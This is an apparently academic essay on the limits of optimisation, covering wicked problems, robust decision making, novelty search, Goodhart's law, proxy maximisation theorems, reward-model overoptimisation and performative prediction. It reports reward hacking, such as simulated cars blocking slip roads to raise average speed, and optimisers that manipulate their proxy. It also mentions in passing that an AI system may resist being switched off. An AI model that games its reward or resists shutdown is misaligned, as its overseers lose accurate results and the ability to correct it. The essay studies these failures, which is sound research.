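Suppose a council wants to shorten journeys across a river. It decides to maximise the minutes saved per pound spent, and considers a bridge, a faster ferry and a wider road to an existing crossing. At a public meeting, councillors learn that many people cross only because the clinic on their own side has closed. Reopening it would save more travel than any of the three schemes, but the council had not considered it. Other residents say they meet their neighbours on the old ferry, and some people who had never thought about this come to care whether the ferry survives. A calculation made before the meeting would have left out both the clinic and the ferry's social value, and might have led the council to build the bridge.

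A defender of optimisation can argue that the council's real objective was always the residents' wellbeing, and that minutes per pound was only a first guess at it. Russell similarly proposes that, instead of having a fixed objective, a machine should be uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behaviour. Such a machine can maximise expected value across all the objectives people might have, and it has a reason to ask questions before it acts.

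This reply works well for the clinic, because residents already wanted medical care nearby and the council didn't know. It works less well for the ferry if some residents had no view on it until the discussion. The council could instead aim to satisfy the preferences people will end up with, but those depend partly on what it builds. The scheme that leaves people easiest to please might then score highest. To rule that out, somebody has to decide which changes in people's preferences are acceptable, and Rittel and Webber would say this decision belongs to the wicked part of the problem.

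Many public problems are partly wicked and partly tame. Once the council has decided on a ferry, for example, finding the cheapest safe design for the landing stage is a fairly tame problem. Later policy scholars, including John Alford and Brian Head, have treated wickedness as a matter of degree, which seems right.

These problems count mainly against optimisation as a procedure, in which people fix the objective at the outset and then search for the best option. They count against optimisation as a standard for judging options only where people form their goals during the work, because a goal that people merely discover already applied to the options before they found it. A historian could still describe the council as having maximised something, but only after it had finished choosing.

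### When nobody agrees on the probabilities

In other problems, people know what they want but not what to expect. The walker with the umbrella had a forecast of 0.6 and could check such forecasts against hundreds of past mornings. A water company planning for the 2070s has several climate models that give different projections, and it cannot check them against the decades it is planning for. Researchers use the term *deep uncertainty* when the people involved in a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how actions lead to results, how likely the possible futures are, or how to value the results.

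Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND, a policy research organisation, set out an approach to such decisions in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). A conventional analysis settles the probabilities and then calculates the best plan. In *robust decision making*, as this approach became known, analysts begin with candidate plans and look for the futures in which each would fail. In its usual form it has five steps:

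1. The analysts and decision makers list the uncertainties, the actions available, the models that connect actions to results, and the measures of success.
2. They run each plan through the models in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of assumptions.
3. They look for the conditions that best separate the futures in which a plan does badly from those in which it does well.
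4. They compare how the plans perform under those conditions.
5. They design better plans, often ones that start small and change course when certain signs appear, and test these in the same way.

Lempert and David Groves applied the method to a water agency in Southern California. They found that the agency's existing plan became very expensive mainly when three things happened together: rainfall dropped sharply, climate change reduced imported water more than expected, and less rain reached the groundwater. The agency could watch for these conditions without first agreeing on how likely they were.

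Analysts often compare plans by their *regret*, which is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best plan for that future. In this made-up example, a town can do little, expand its water supply in stages, or build a large reservoir now. Each cell gives the total cost in millions, with the regret in brackets.

| Plan | Wet future | Middling future | Dry future | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
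| Do little | 10 (0) | 50 (10) | 120 (60) | 60 |
| Expand in stages | 30 (20) | 40 (0) | 70 (10) | 20 |
| Build the reservoir | 60 (50) | 60 (20) | 60 (0) | 50 |

Expanding in stages is the cheapest plan only in the middling future, but it never costs over 20 million more than the cheapest plan. If the town wants to minimise its largest possible regret, it will choose to expand in stages.

That is also an optimisation problem, in which the town minimises its largest regret. This objective is odd too, because adding a plan that the town rejects can change which of the other plans it chooses. Suppose an engineer proposes a huge pipeline that would cost 100 million in a wet or middling future but only 15 million in a dry one, because the town could sell water to its neighbours. The pipeline's largest regret is 90 million, so the town rejects it. But the lowest possible cost in a dry future is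 now 15 million, so the regret there is 55 million for expanding in stages and 45 million for the reservoir. The reservoir's largest regret is still 50 million, in the wet future, so the town switches to the reservoir.

Minimising the largest regret is only one way to use the table, and Lempert and his colleagues don't require it. Another is to work out which probabilities would give each plan the lowest expected cost. In the original table, doing little can have the lowest expected cost only if the chance of a dry future is below two in seven, or about 29 per cent. The reservoir can have the lowest only if that chance is above two thirds. Between those thresholds, expanding in stages has the lowest expected cost, however the remaining probability is divided between the wet and middling futures. Two experts who put the chance of a dry future at 35 and 60 per cent can therefore recommend the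 same plan without resolving their disagreement.

A strict expected-utility theorist would say that the town should simply act on its best estimate. Leonard Savage extended von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to people who start with no probabilities, and showed that if their preferences meet certain axioms, they choose as if they had some. But his result doesn't determine what the town's probabilities should be, and an estimate made up for the purpose may hide how much the answer depends on it. The thresholds of 29 per cent and two thirds show where the disagreement would matter.

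Deep uncertainty thus counts against the common procedure of choosing a single set of probabilities and calculating the best plan from it. Expected cost can still serve as a standard, since the town can use it to find the thresholds. But when reasonable estimates fall on both sides of a threshold, expected cost no longer identifies a single best plan, and the town needs some further way to decide. If the town chooses to minimise its largest regret, its behaviour still fits optimisation as description, with regret as the objective.

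### Plans with no best member

The town chose from three plans, but in most real planning, people can always add another step to a plan or combine it with a different one. The idea of a best plan may then not make sense. *Logical Foundations for Decision-Theoretic Planning*, a short paper in the proceedings of AAAI's 2001 symposium *Game Theoretic and Decision Theoretic Agents*, argues that optimality is ill-defined for plans. The philosopher John Pollock develops the argument at length in *Against Optimality*.

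He begins by arguing that we should evaluate plans rather than single actions. Suppose an agent has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver with a one-ton truck. Delivering each metal is worth 10, each trip subtracts 1, and carrying both metals at once subtracts an expected 5 for damage to the springs. Taking both at once is then worth 20 − 1 − 5 = 14, and taking either alone is worth 9, so an agent that picks the best single action will overload the truck. Two separate trips are worth 18, but the agent will see this only if it evaluates them together as a plan.

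Pollock argues that if an agent could adopt a plan only when no competing plan had a higher expected value, it would almost never adopt one. He describes an office robot that must deliver a copy of a document to one of two offices. Suppose the plan for the first office is worth 6, the plan for the second is worth 5, and recharging the battery is worth another 4. The robot cannot adopt the plan for the second office, because the plan for the first is worth more. But delivering to the second office and then recharging is worth 9, which beats the plan for the first office alone. Delivering to the first office and recharging is worth 10, but adding another useful errand to the rival plan can put that plan ahead again. As long as there are more errands to add, every plan has a better competitor.

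The agent needed to combine two unrelated trips with the truck to get the right answer, so a rule against plans that combine unrelated errands would have prevented it from doing so.

Another possible solution is to compare only *universal plans*, which specify what the agent will do in every situation for the rest of its existence. Nobody can extend such a plan, so a best one might exist. Pollock replies that no real agent could construct one. If the agent distinguishes only 300 yes-or-no features of the world, it must plan for 2³⁰⁰ situations, or about 10⁹⁰, which he compares with an estimated 10⁷⁸ elementary particles in the universe.

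Pollock reinforces this with a puzzle. A table holds 300 numbered blocks, each with a button that costs $2 to press and makes a robot arm try to remove the block. Each block removed earns $100. On average, half the blocks are greasy. The arm succeeds with a greasy block one time in ten and always succeeds with the others. The player has 300 chances to press a button and may pay $1 between presses to look at the table. Everyone Pollock asked quickly saw that the best plan is to press each button once and never look, which earns an expected $53 per block, or $15,900 in all. He found that none of the planning programs he had surveyed a few years earlier could solve the puzzle, and most could not even represent it. The people succeeded because they ignored nearly all the situations that a universal plan would cover. Because the puzzle has a best plan, it is stronger support for Pollock's point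 about how agents should search than for his point that a best plan may not exist.

Pollock's alternative is *locally global planning*. The agent keeps a master plan, which combines all the plans it has adopted but not yet carried out. It judges any proposed change by how much the change would add to the expected value of the whole:

marginal expected value of a change = expected value of the master plan with the change − expected value without it.

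It is rational to change a master plan if the change increases its value. The office robot, having already decided to recharge, has a master plan worth 4. Adding the first office raises this to 10 and adding the second raises it to 9, so the robot chooses the first. The comparison is now fair because the rest of the robot's plans are the same in both cases. Similarly, an agent that has planned a single trip with the truck can replace it with two trips and gain 4. *Plans and Decisions* (Pollock, 2005) describes decision-making as "a non-terminating process without a precise target". An agent acts on the best plan it has so far and replaces that plan whenever it finds a better one, rather than stopping at a plan that is good enough.

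This is probably still optimisation. Pollock's agent has an objective, the expected value of its master plan, and keeps changing the plan to increase it. The local methods used to train neural networks work in a similar way, and they are standard optimisation methods. It is also not unusual in mathematics for there to be no best option. In the sequence ½, ¾, ⅞, …, every number is smaller than the next, but someone who wants to get within a hundredth of the upper limit, 1, can stop at the seventh. Similarly, if the value of plans has an upper limit, some plan comes as close to it as anyone likes.

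Pollock can reply that a real agent doesn't know where the limit is or how close it has come. That seems right, and it means the agent can't follow the instruction "find the best plan". His own method also has gaps. To make it practical, he assumes that the values of separate plans can usually be added together and that an agent can detect the exceptions with a feasible amount of reasoning. He calls his outline of an implementation highly speculative.

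The argument is therefore strongest against a procedure that acts only once it has found the best plan. It also counts against a standard that rules out every plan that isn't the best. But agents can still use an objective to judge plans, because one master plan can be better than another even if none is best. We can also describe Pollock's agent as optimising, since it keeps increasing the same quantity.

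### Objectives that lead the search astray

In all these cases, the problem statement was missing something. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who study evolutionary algorithms, by contrast chose a problem with a clear objective and a simple test of success. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), they found that a program was much more likely to reach the goal if its score ignored the goal.

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores each one, usually on progress towards the objective, and makes altered copies of those that score highly. This fails when reaching the objective requires going through candidates that score badly. Lehman and Stanley give the example of a woven finger trap, which tightens when people try to pull their fingers out. To escape, they have to push further in, but a score based on how far their fingers have come out would penalise that move.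 Lehman and Stanley call such objectives *deceptive*.

In *novelty search*, the score measures how different a candidate's behaviour is from behaviour the program has already seen. The designer first chooses how to describe behaviour. The program then repeats these steps:

1. It tests each candidate and records its behaviour x.
2. It finds the k most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier discoveries.
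3. It scores the candidate by the average distance to them, ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)], where μ₁ to μₖ are those behaviours.
4. It adds the candidate to the archive if the score is above a threshold, and breeds from the candidates with the highest scores.

The program also checks whether any candidate has reached the goal, but only so that it knows when to stop.

Lehman and Stanley tested this on simulated robots in a maze. Each robot had six sensors that measured the distance to obstacles and four that showed the direction of the goal, and a small neural network controlled its movement. An evolutionary algorithm altered the networks, and only the scoring differed between versions of the experiment. In one version, robots scored higher the closer they finished to the goal, measured in a straight line. In another, they scored higher for finishing far from where other robots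 had finished. A third version assigned scores at random. The mazes had dead ends close to the goal, so a robot could score well in the first version by getting stuck in one.

| Maze | Runs of each method | Solved with novelty | Solved with distance to goal | Solved with random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 | 40 | 40 | 21 |
| Hard | 40 | 39 | 3 | 4 |
| Hard, with two walls removed | 100 | 5 | 2 | not tested |

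In the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average, while search guided by the distance score needed about 56,000. In the hard maze, search guided by the distance score did no better than chance. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) later reported a similar result in its hardest maze, where novelty search succeeded in 48 of 100 runs and search guided by the objective succeeded in none.

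Novelty search needs an environment in which doing something new usually requires learning something useful. In the maze with two walls removed, robots could leave and finish somewhere new by wandering across the empty space, without learning how to get around walls. The difference between 5 and 2 successes in 100 is too small to count as evidence for either method.

The strongest objection is that novelty search is itself optimisation. Lehman and Stanley write that it "explicitly maximizes novelty", and the program still breeds from the highest-scoring candidates. The designer also uses knowledge of the goal to choose how to describe behaviour. Lehman and Stanley recorded where each robot finished because the task was to finish in a particular place. When they described behaviour only by the distance to the goal, so that robots on opposite sides of it could count as the same, novelty search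 solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs. The description didn't have to be precise, though. The method still worked, about three times more slowly, when the program recorded only which of the 16 squares of a coarse grid each robot finished in.

The distance score was arguably also at fault, because it measured the straight line to the goal. If it had measured the length of the open path, getting stuck in a dead end would not have looked like progress, but a designer needs to know the way through the maze to write that score. Lehman and Stanley argue that in ambitious problems nobody knows the intermediate steps in advance, so nobody can write a score that rewards them. This seems plausible for invention and research, but the maze can't show how often real objectives are deceptive, because the experimenters placed its dead ends on purpose.

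So their results count against using the measure of success to guide the search. They don't count against using the goal to measure success, since Lehman and Stanley judged every method by whether a robot reached it. The description "maximises novelty" fits their novelty-seeking program, but "maximises closeness to the goal" doesn't, even for runs that reach the goal.

More recent AI systems combine this kind of exploration with an explicit objective. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses language models to rewrite computer programs and keeps a varied collection of earlier programs to build on, but the user has to provide a function that scores each program automatically. The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang et al., 2025) is a coding agent that rewrites its own code. It keeps an archive of earlier versions and, when choosing which to modify next, favours those that score well on coding tests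 and those with few descendants so far. A mediocre version can therefore become the ancestor of a good one. The agent's score on a benchmark of software repairs rose from 20 to 50 per cent, and a variant that always built on the latest version did worse. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, also from 2025, rates each version by how well its descendants perform, so a version that scores poorly itself can still rank highly. The coding tests remain the objective in both machines, but a version's own score does not alone decide whether the search continues from it.

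## What goes wrong when a measurable stand-in is maximised?

Lehman and Stanley's maze robots had a clear goal, but scoring them on progress towards it made it harder to reach. In many other problems, the score leaves out part of what people want. Schools want to educate pupils but measure test results, governments want people to live well but measure GDP, and university departments want good research but count publications. *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, states that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A head teacher can learn a good deal from test results about what pupils know, but she learns less once teachers' pay depends on the results and lessons turn into practice for the test.

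Maximising a *proxy*, a simpler measure used in place of what people really value, does not always lead to bad outcomes. For example, someone who aims for more steps a day may well get healthier. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth asks when maximising a proxy does lead to bad outcomes. He starts from a model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, by the computer scientists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), and changes the conditions under which it predicts harm.

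### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

The model describes the world by a list of numerical *features*, such as how happy people are or how much beauty there is, each with a lowest possible value. *True utility* measures how good the world is and depends on all the features, while the proxy depends on only some of them. A cost function determines which states of the world are feasible. Increasing any feature always raises the cost, so at some point people can only get more of one feature by giving up some of another. Optimisation moves the world through feasible states towards one where the proxy is as high as possible.

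Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles on a final state, every feature missing from the proxy will be at its minimum. If a missing feature were still above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free some resources without changing the proxy. Those resources could then be used to increase a feature that the proxy does include, which would raise the proxy. The original state therefore could not have had the highest possible proxy value.

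Neth's example has two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). True utility is x + y, neither feature can fall below 0, and the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best feasible state has about 3.32 of each, for a true utility of 6.64. But beauty is hard to measure, so someone maximises happiness alone. The table shows one route starting at (3, 3), on which beauty falls only when happiness can't increase otherwise.

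| Stage | Happiness | Beauty | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| One unit of beauty given up | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Two units given up | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

True utility rises at first because spare resources can be used to increase happiness. After that, the optimiser keeps trading beauty for happiness because its objective doesn't include beauty. Each unit of beauty given up adds less happiness than the one before, falling from 0.42 for the first to 0.08 for the last. True utility ends at 4.25, below its starting value of 6.

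Someone who starts at (2, 2), worth 4, reaches the same end point and gains 0.25. But on the way she can pass through (4, 2), worth 6, so she too would have done better to stop early.

### When this does harm

Driving a feature to its minimum does little harm if the feature matters little, so the theorem alone doesn't show that maximising a proxy is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition that Neth calls *Compactness*. For any level of true utility, the states that are at least that good and that the cost function allows must form a closed and bounded set, even without the features' lower limits. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that the cost function rules out or that is worse than that level.

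Under this condition, maximising a proxy can push true utility below any level if some feature missing from the proxy can fall far enough. If beauty could fall to −10 in the example, the optimiser would lower it that far to gain another 0.07 of happiness, and true utility would end at about −5.68.

Neth has two objections to Compactness. First, it doesn't guarantee harm in the actual case, because the harm depends on how far the missing features can fall. The example satisfies Compactness, yet someone who starts at (2, 2) ends up better off, because beauty can't go below 0. Second, Compactness excludes cases where harm plainly occurs. If utility has a lower limit, every feasible state is at least as good as that limit, and the set of feasible states is unbounded, so Compactness fails. But we can compress the example's utilities into the range from 0 to 1 without changing how the states rank,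 and maximising happiness will still take the world from (3, 3) to a worse state.

He proposes two conditions instead:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every feasible state with the highest true utility, some feature missing from the proxy is above its minimum.
- *Actual Balance*: some missing feature is above its minimum now, and every feasible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than the present one.

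If Minimal Balance holds, maximising the proxy can't lead to the best state, because it drives every feature missing from the proxy to its minimum. If Actual Balance holds, maximising the proxy eventually leaves the world worse than it was at the start. The example satisfies Minimal Balance from either starting point, since the best state has plenty of beauty. It satisfies Actual Balance only from (3, 3), because the best state without beauty is worth 4.25, which is less than the value of (3, 3), 6, but more than the value of the other starting point, 4.

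These conditions also require less precise values. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance only on which states are better than others. Actual Balance doesn't need a complete ranking, so someone who thinks many options are on a par can accept it.

I would not read too much into the step from Actual Balance to harm, which is very short.

We can be only as confident in the conclusion as we are that a particular case satisfies the condition. Neth's example is persuasive, because if a department's papers now have some significance, no number of insignificant ones would make up for losing it. The assumption about cost is easier to doubt. A factory that maximises output and ignores its workers' health will not drive their health to its minimum, because sick workers produce less. Past a certain point, letting their health decline saves nothing, so the first step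 of the proof fails. Their health may still end up worse than it should be.

The model has other limits, most of which Neth acknowledges. It leaves out uncertainty, although he sketches a way to add it by treating each feature as an expected value. It attributes every change in the world to the optimiser, and it covers only some kinds of proxy. A proxy can also include something it shouldn't. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent can collect a large reward at its goal, but must then wait a long time before collecting it again. If the proxy also gives a twentieth of that reward for every moment spent at a stepping stone on the way, and the wait is long enough, the agent gets the most proxy reward by staying there forever.

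Most importantly, the theorem describes where the process ends but not how soon. A very capable optimiser might reach that point quickly. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares a robot with random controls, which falls over and lies there, with a superintelligent robot that might rearrange the world to maximise a random function of its camera input. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, an agent that fully maximises a fixed objective based on outcomes causes a catastrophe unless its designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount gives good results. The proof assumes that pursuing an arbitrary objective competently is much worse than acting in ignorance, which is plausible for a superintelligence but much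 less so for a recommendation system.

### Evidence from trained models

Developers of language models often ask people to compare pairs of responses, train a *reward model* to predict which response people prefer, and then train the language model to score highly on it. The reward model is a proxy for people's judgement. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as this optimisation continues. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they replaced people with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its choices and used these as proxies.

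In one method, *best-of-n*, the language model writes n responses and the proxy picks its favourite. A larger n means harder optimisation. The researchers measured how far this moved the model from its original behaviour by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The gold reward, measured from its starting level, followed the formula

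R = d(α − βd),

where α and β are positive numbers that depend on the proxy. The reward rises until d = α/2β, then falls, and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. They chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with log d in place of the second d. More training data for the proxy led to higher gold rewards and less decline.

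Random error in the proxy can't explain the decline by itself. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise follow bell curves of equal width. Responses that score 2 points above the mean on the proxy will, on average, be 1 point above the mean on the gold reward. Choosing higher scores still helps, though only half as much as it appears to. Gao and colleagues think the decline happens mainly because optimisation produces responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were better in its training data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

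David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant call these two Goodhart effects *regressional* and *extremal*, and they distinguish two more. In the *causal* kind, the proxy and the goal are correlated only because they share a cause, so raising one does not raise the other. In the *adversarial* kind, an agent deliberately manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their formulas might fail for more capable ones.

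*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern in methods that train no separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much further developers can optimise if they collect more comparisons. They used a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity, this 500-fold increase in data would raise it by only about 40 per cent. For their smallest proxy, the plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for this exact formula.

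The gold standard in these experiments was itself a model, so they measured the gap between one proxy and a better one. The results don't include any further gap between the better proxy and what people want.

The decline also does not always happen. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) generated thousands of small artificial environments with random true rewards and proxies that differed from them to varying degrees. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. That percentage depends on the environments and proxies used, but the result shows that an imperfect proxy can often be optimised hard without this decline.

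In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) studied proxies that initially look reasonable. They define a good proxy as one that is positively correlated with the true reward across the situations and actions that arise under a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving. *Reward hacking* occurs when optimising the proxy produces a lower true reward than the base policy. In one of their simulations, a few automated cars helped regulate traffic. The true goal was to shorten everyone's journeys, and the proxy was average speed, which is normally higher when journeys are shorter. The cars that maximised average speed blocked the slip roads, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while drivers trying to join it waited indefinitely.

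The table gives the true reward in five tasks, and a higher reward is better. The penalty in the fourth column discourages the system from reaching situations and taking actions that are rare under the base policy.

| Task | Base policy | Trained on proxy | Trained on proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
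| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model responses | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In every task, training on the proxy alone did worse than not training at all. The language model's "true" reward was itself another reward model, and the researchers didn't train on it because they found that enough optimisation could hack it too.

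### Neth's dilemma and the ways out

Anyone who applies decision theory has to choose a utility function to maximise. Neth argues that a broad function, which depends on everything that matters, is usually too complicated to write down, while a narrow one, such as money or GDP, is easy to write down but will eventually fail as a proxy. He concludes that decision procedures based on maximising a function are often self-defeating in the long run, and he includes cost-benefit analysis and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources.

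This is a problem for optimisation as a procedure but not as a standard, because Neth uses true utility to judge that the proxy has failed. Measuring more is also sometimes worthwhile. In his example, maximising happiness alone gives 2.40 less utility than the best feasible state, so finding out what matters and maximising that would be worthwhile if the effort reduced utility by no more than 2.40.

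One possible response is to keep preferences consistent without writing down a utility function, since people whose preferences satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms already maximise some function. Neth replies that consistency gives very little guidance. A department that cares only about its number of publications can have perfectly consistent preferences, and so can an AI system that kills everyone.

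Another option is to keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show how this could work, using the *sensitivity* of each feature, which is how much true utility a little more of it adds per unit of resources used. At each stage, the proxy includes only the most and least sensitive features, and the optimiser must leave the others as they are. Their example is a content recommendation system with four features: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's wellbeing. True utility is their sum, and limited resources keep the sum of their squares to at most 100. Suppose the levels are 8, 4, 4 and 2, a total of 18. Here, scarcer features are more sensitive, so the first proxy includes the 8 and the 2. Trading between them brings both to 5.83 and raises the total to 19.66. Two more trades, each between a 5.83 and a 4, bring all four features to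 5 and the total to 20, the highest possible.

This works because the designer knows every sensitivity and can hold the other features constant. Neth points out that someone who could measure all that would hardly need a proxy. In a weaker but more realistic version, people correct a proxy when they see it going wrong. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives conditions under which maximising a corrected proxy does no worse than a reference policy.

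Neth's third option, which he calls "chill optimization", is to maximise the best available proxy, stop when things start getting worse, and look for a better proxy. People need to know only whether true utility is rising or falling. Starting from (3, 3), they would stop at a true utility of 6.58, close to the best possible 6.64. But harm may appear late or have some other cause, such as a natural disaster, and an AI system may not let people switch it off. Neth thinks this last problem is probably easier to solve than finding the right proxy for every state.

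Machine learning researchers call this *early stopping*. Karwowski and colleagues derive a version that provably avoids the decline, though it can miss some reward that further training would have gained. Any such guarantee needs some information about how far the proxy may be from the true reward, because the proxy's score keeps rising whether or not the true reward does. A common alternative is to penalise a language model for moving away from its original behaviour, measured by KL divergence. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had much the same effect as early stopping and gave no higher gold reward at a given KL divergence, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

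The penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues propose comes with a guarantee. If r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)],

where χ² measures how far the new policy's situations and actions depart from those of the base policy, and each gain is in standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.8 and a χ² of 1, a proxy gain of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5. If χ² is 4, a proxy gain of 1.2 guarantees nothing. Quantilizers, which choose at random among a trusted source's better options, also work by staying close to familiar behaviour.

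When small changes in action add up, it matters that a penalty covers unusual situations as well as unusual actions. In the insulin task, a policy could give doses close to the usual ones and still take patients' glucose far outside the healthy range, and penalising unusual actions alone didn't improve on the base policy. The table somewhat overstates how well the better penalty would work in practice, because its results use the penalty strength that worked best, and a designer who can't observe the true reward has no direct way to find that strength.

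### How hard to optimise

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt gives an example from everyday decision-making. An executive asks her assistant to get her to a meeting in a nearby city as fast as possible. The assistant compares a taxi with a train, then considers a helicopter, a driver willing to break the speed limit, and finally a private jet that takes off from the street, with a parachute jump onto the hotel roof. Each plan is faster than the last, but the plans soon become absurd. Taxis and trains came to mind first because people use them often, which they do because these options are reasonably cheap, safe and legal. The assistant loses the benefit of that knowledge when he searches hard for speed.

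Cotton-Barratt recommends some combination of thinking more about the purpose and optimising less hard. He suggests that it is often worth spending 3 to 30 per cent of an activity's time thinking about its purpose. If each doubling of that time improves the results by 10 per cent, as his toy calculation assumes, the best share is about 12 per cent. On this view, hard optimisation makes most sense when the proxy is already good or when the options differ so much that a better proxy would be unlikely to change their order.

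The first condition fits the experiments well, since better reward models tolerated more optimisation. The second needs more care, because if one plan looks a thousand times better than another on the few things someone has measured, the things she hasn't measured may matter just as much. Neth's example suggests that it also matters how much waste there is to remove. From (2, 2), maximising happiness can add 2 to true utility before it reduces beauty. From (3, 3), it can add only 0.58, and from the best state, any increase in happiness makes things worse.

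## Should a forecaster be built to optimise its score?

A forecaster's score is also a measurable stand-in, in this case for accuracy, but weather services and machine learning researchers optimise such scores as hard as they can, usually without harm. This works because they use *proper scoring rules*, which give the best expected score to someone who reports the probability they believe. A rule is *strictly proper* if every other report has a worse expected score.

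The squared gap that served as the loss in the rain example is one of these rules, the *Brier score*. If the chance of an event is q and the forecast is p, the expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right measures how inaccurate the forecast is. The second measures how uncertain the event is, and it remains even when the forecast is perfect. A weather forecaster can't change q, so she can lower her expected loss only by bringing p closer to q.

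Some plausible scores reward a forecaster for misreporting her beliefs. If the loss is the absolute difference between her stated probability of rain, p, and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain), a forecaster who thinks rain is 60 per cent likely has an expected loss of 0.6(1 − p) + 0.4p = 0.6 − 0.2p. This is lowest when p is 1, so she would do best to say that rain is certain.

Another strictly proper rule, the logarithmic score, is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that this score is the negative of the loss developers use to train language models to predict text. Limited training data can lead such a model to fit the accidents of that data too closely, but a better expected score on new cases still means a more accurate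 forecast.

All this assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event. Most work on scoring rules makes this assumption, according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), which cites McCarthy's explicit statement of it from 1956.

### When a forecast changes the event

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* when it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Traffic forecasts change which roads people take, and crime forecasts change where the police go.

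In a made-up example, a newspaper publishes a forecast, p, of the chance that a town's petrol stations will run dry at the weekend. Drivers who read a high figure fill their tanks early, so the actual chance becomes 0.2 + 0.7p. The only forecast that is still correct after people have read it is two thirds, the solution of p = 0.2 + 0.7p. The table splits the expected Brier loss of four forecasts into its two terms.

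| Published forecast | Resulting chance | Inaccuracy, (p − q)² | Uncertainty, q(1 − q) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.200 |
| 50% | 55% | 0.003 | 0.248 | 0.250 |
| 66.7% | 66.7% | 0 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.100 |

The accurate forecast has an expected loss of 0.222, while reporting that a shortage is certain has a loss of 0.10. The false report adds 0.01 to the loss through inaccuracy but removes 0.13 through lower uncertainty, because a shortage that is 90 per cent likely is easier to predict than one that is 67 per cent likely. Even a forecast of zero, which is wrong by 20 percentage points, scores better than the accurate forecast. A newspaper that optimised its score would therefore report that a shortage is certain, and so cause more shortages.

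The distortion is smaller when readers respond less to the forecast. If the accurate forecast is still two thirds but each extra point in the forecast adds only 0.2 points to the chance, the best-scoring report is about 72 per cent, which makes the shortage 68 per cent likely. The Brier score is now a flawed proxy because it also measures how predictable the world is, which did no harm while forecasters couldn't affect that.

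### Stable and optimal forecasts

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two properties that someone might want in a performative forecaster. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower expected loss when each is judged on the outcomes it brings about. It is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower expected loss on the outcomes that *this* model brings about. In the petrol example, the optimal forecast is 100 per cent and the stable one is two thirds. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that in general neither property implies the other.

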